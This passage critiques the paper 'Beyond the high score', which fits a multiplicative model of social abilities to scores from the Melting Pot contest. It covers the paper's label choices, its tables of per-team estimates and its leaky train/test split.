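*Beyond the high score* (2025) applies a layout to all 26 final entries and concentrates on social abilities instead of games. Its authors include Leibo and Trivedi, so part of this criticism comes from Melting Pot's designers and the contest's organizers. They proceeded as follows:

1. They averaged each entry's scores over every five episodes, which gave 16 scores per scenario, or 4 for the eight weaker entries that had played fewer episodes.
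2. They started from the organizers' 16 yes-or-no labels and removed the duplicates. "Partner choice", "time pressure" and "ostracism" applied to exactly the same scenarios, as did "teaching" and "sanctioning".
3. They kept only labels that went with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. Seven remained: visiting, prosocial newcomers, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.
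4. They fitted a separate layout for each entry on 80% of its scores and tested the predictions on the rest.
5. They drew conclusions only from entries for which the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

The model works like this. An entry has an ability θⱼ for each demand j and a base chance ρ, all between 0 and 1. For a given scenario, let λⱼ be θⱼ if the scenario makes demand j and ρ if it doesn't. The predicted score is

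Λ = λ₁ · λ₂ · … · λ₇,

and the actual scores scatter around it. Because the model multiplies, one weak ability lowers the prediction however strong the others are.

The next table gives the estimates for one entry from each of eleven teams. It leaves out Team 12, whose scores the layout predicted no better than a plain average did. The estimates for low-scoring teams are rough. For example, the 94% interval for Team 9's ability with newcomers runs from 0.30 to 0.91.

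| Team (entry) | Base chance | Visiting | Newcomers | Time pressure | Conventions | Teaching | Forgiveness | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (3) | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 2 (6) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 3 (12) | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 4 (17) | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
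| 5 (8) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 6 (10) | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 7 (14) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 8 (18) | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 9 (22) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 10 (23) | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
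| 11 (24) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

*Beyond the high score* concludes that the top scorers were not consistently the most prosocial. Team 1 was by far the best visitor but had the lowest estimate for reciprocity, while some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for newcomers, conventions and reciprocity. The high scorers differed from the rest in their base chance, which the paper interprets as doing well when a scenario makes no prosocial demands. According to the paper, the leading teams plausibly gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation, and several learned entries had base chances as high as those of the scripts.

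Part of this conclusion depends on how the model defines its terms. With no demands, all seven factors equal ρ, so the predicted score is ρ⁷. Team 1's ρ of 0.84 gives a predicted score of 0.29, and Team 11's ρ of 0.74 gives 0.13, so the gap between their predicted scores is much bigger than the gap between their ρ values. Each ability is also measured relative to the entry's own base chance, so if two entries score the same in scenarios that involve newcomers, the one with the lower base chance gets the higher estimate for handling newcomers.

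Multiplying the factors gives predicted scores, which are easier to compare:

| Demand made by the scenario | Team 1 | Team 4 | Team 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Visiting only | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Newcomers only | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Conventions only | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

In the model, Team 11's ability with newcomers is almost twice Team 1's, yet its predicted score with newcomers is slightly lower. The difference in reciprocity between Teams 1 and 4 is real, since Team 4's predicted score is well above Team 1's. Team 1, the best-scoring team, was therefore weak at reciprocity, which is strong evidence that a high overall score can hide a missing social skill. The evidence that low-scoring teams were better at cooperating than high-scoring ones is much weaker.

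The choice of labels also favours the paper's conclusion. The paper kept the labels that went with lower scores among the 18 better entries, so skills those entries did well on were unlikely to count as prosocial abilities. The discarded labels include "resident", "defence" and "flexibility". A scenario with none of the seven demands may therefore still require some of these skills, and a high base chance does not prove that cooperation was unnecessary there. The names of the remaining abilities are also uncertain. The labels for time pressure and choosing partners always occur together, so the ability called "time pressure" could just as well be the ability to choose partners.

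The predictions are a weaker test than in the contest report. The split put 653 of an entry's 816 scores into training. Each scenario has 16 scores and 653 is not a multiple of 16, so scores from the same scenario must have landed on both sides of the split. The model was therefore predicting more episodes of scenarios it had already seen. Its predictions show that it describes the results reasonably well, but not that it would predict an entry's score in a new scenario.

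*Beyond the high score* acknowledges that some labels apply to only a few scenarios and that its model doesn't account for which game a scenario belongs to. The contest report found that Clean Up and Territory were among the most useful features for predicting scores, so Team 1's strength as a visitor could come mostly from one of these games. The paper recommends that future contests use labels that don't duplicate one another, apply each to more scenarios, and allow for the effect of each game. Four games are probably too few for this. With the more than 50 substrates in version 2.0, a designer could test every demand in several games, then check whether abilities inferred from some of the games predict scores in the others.
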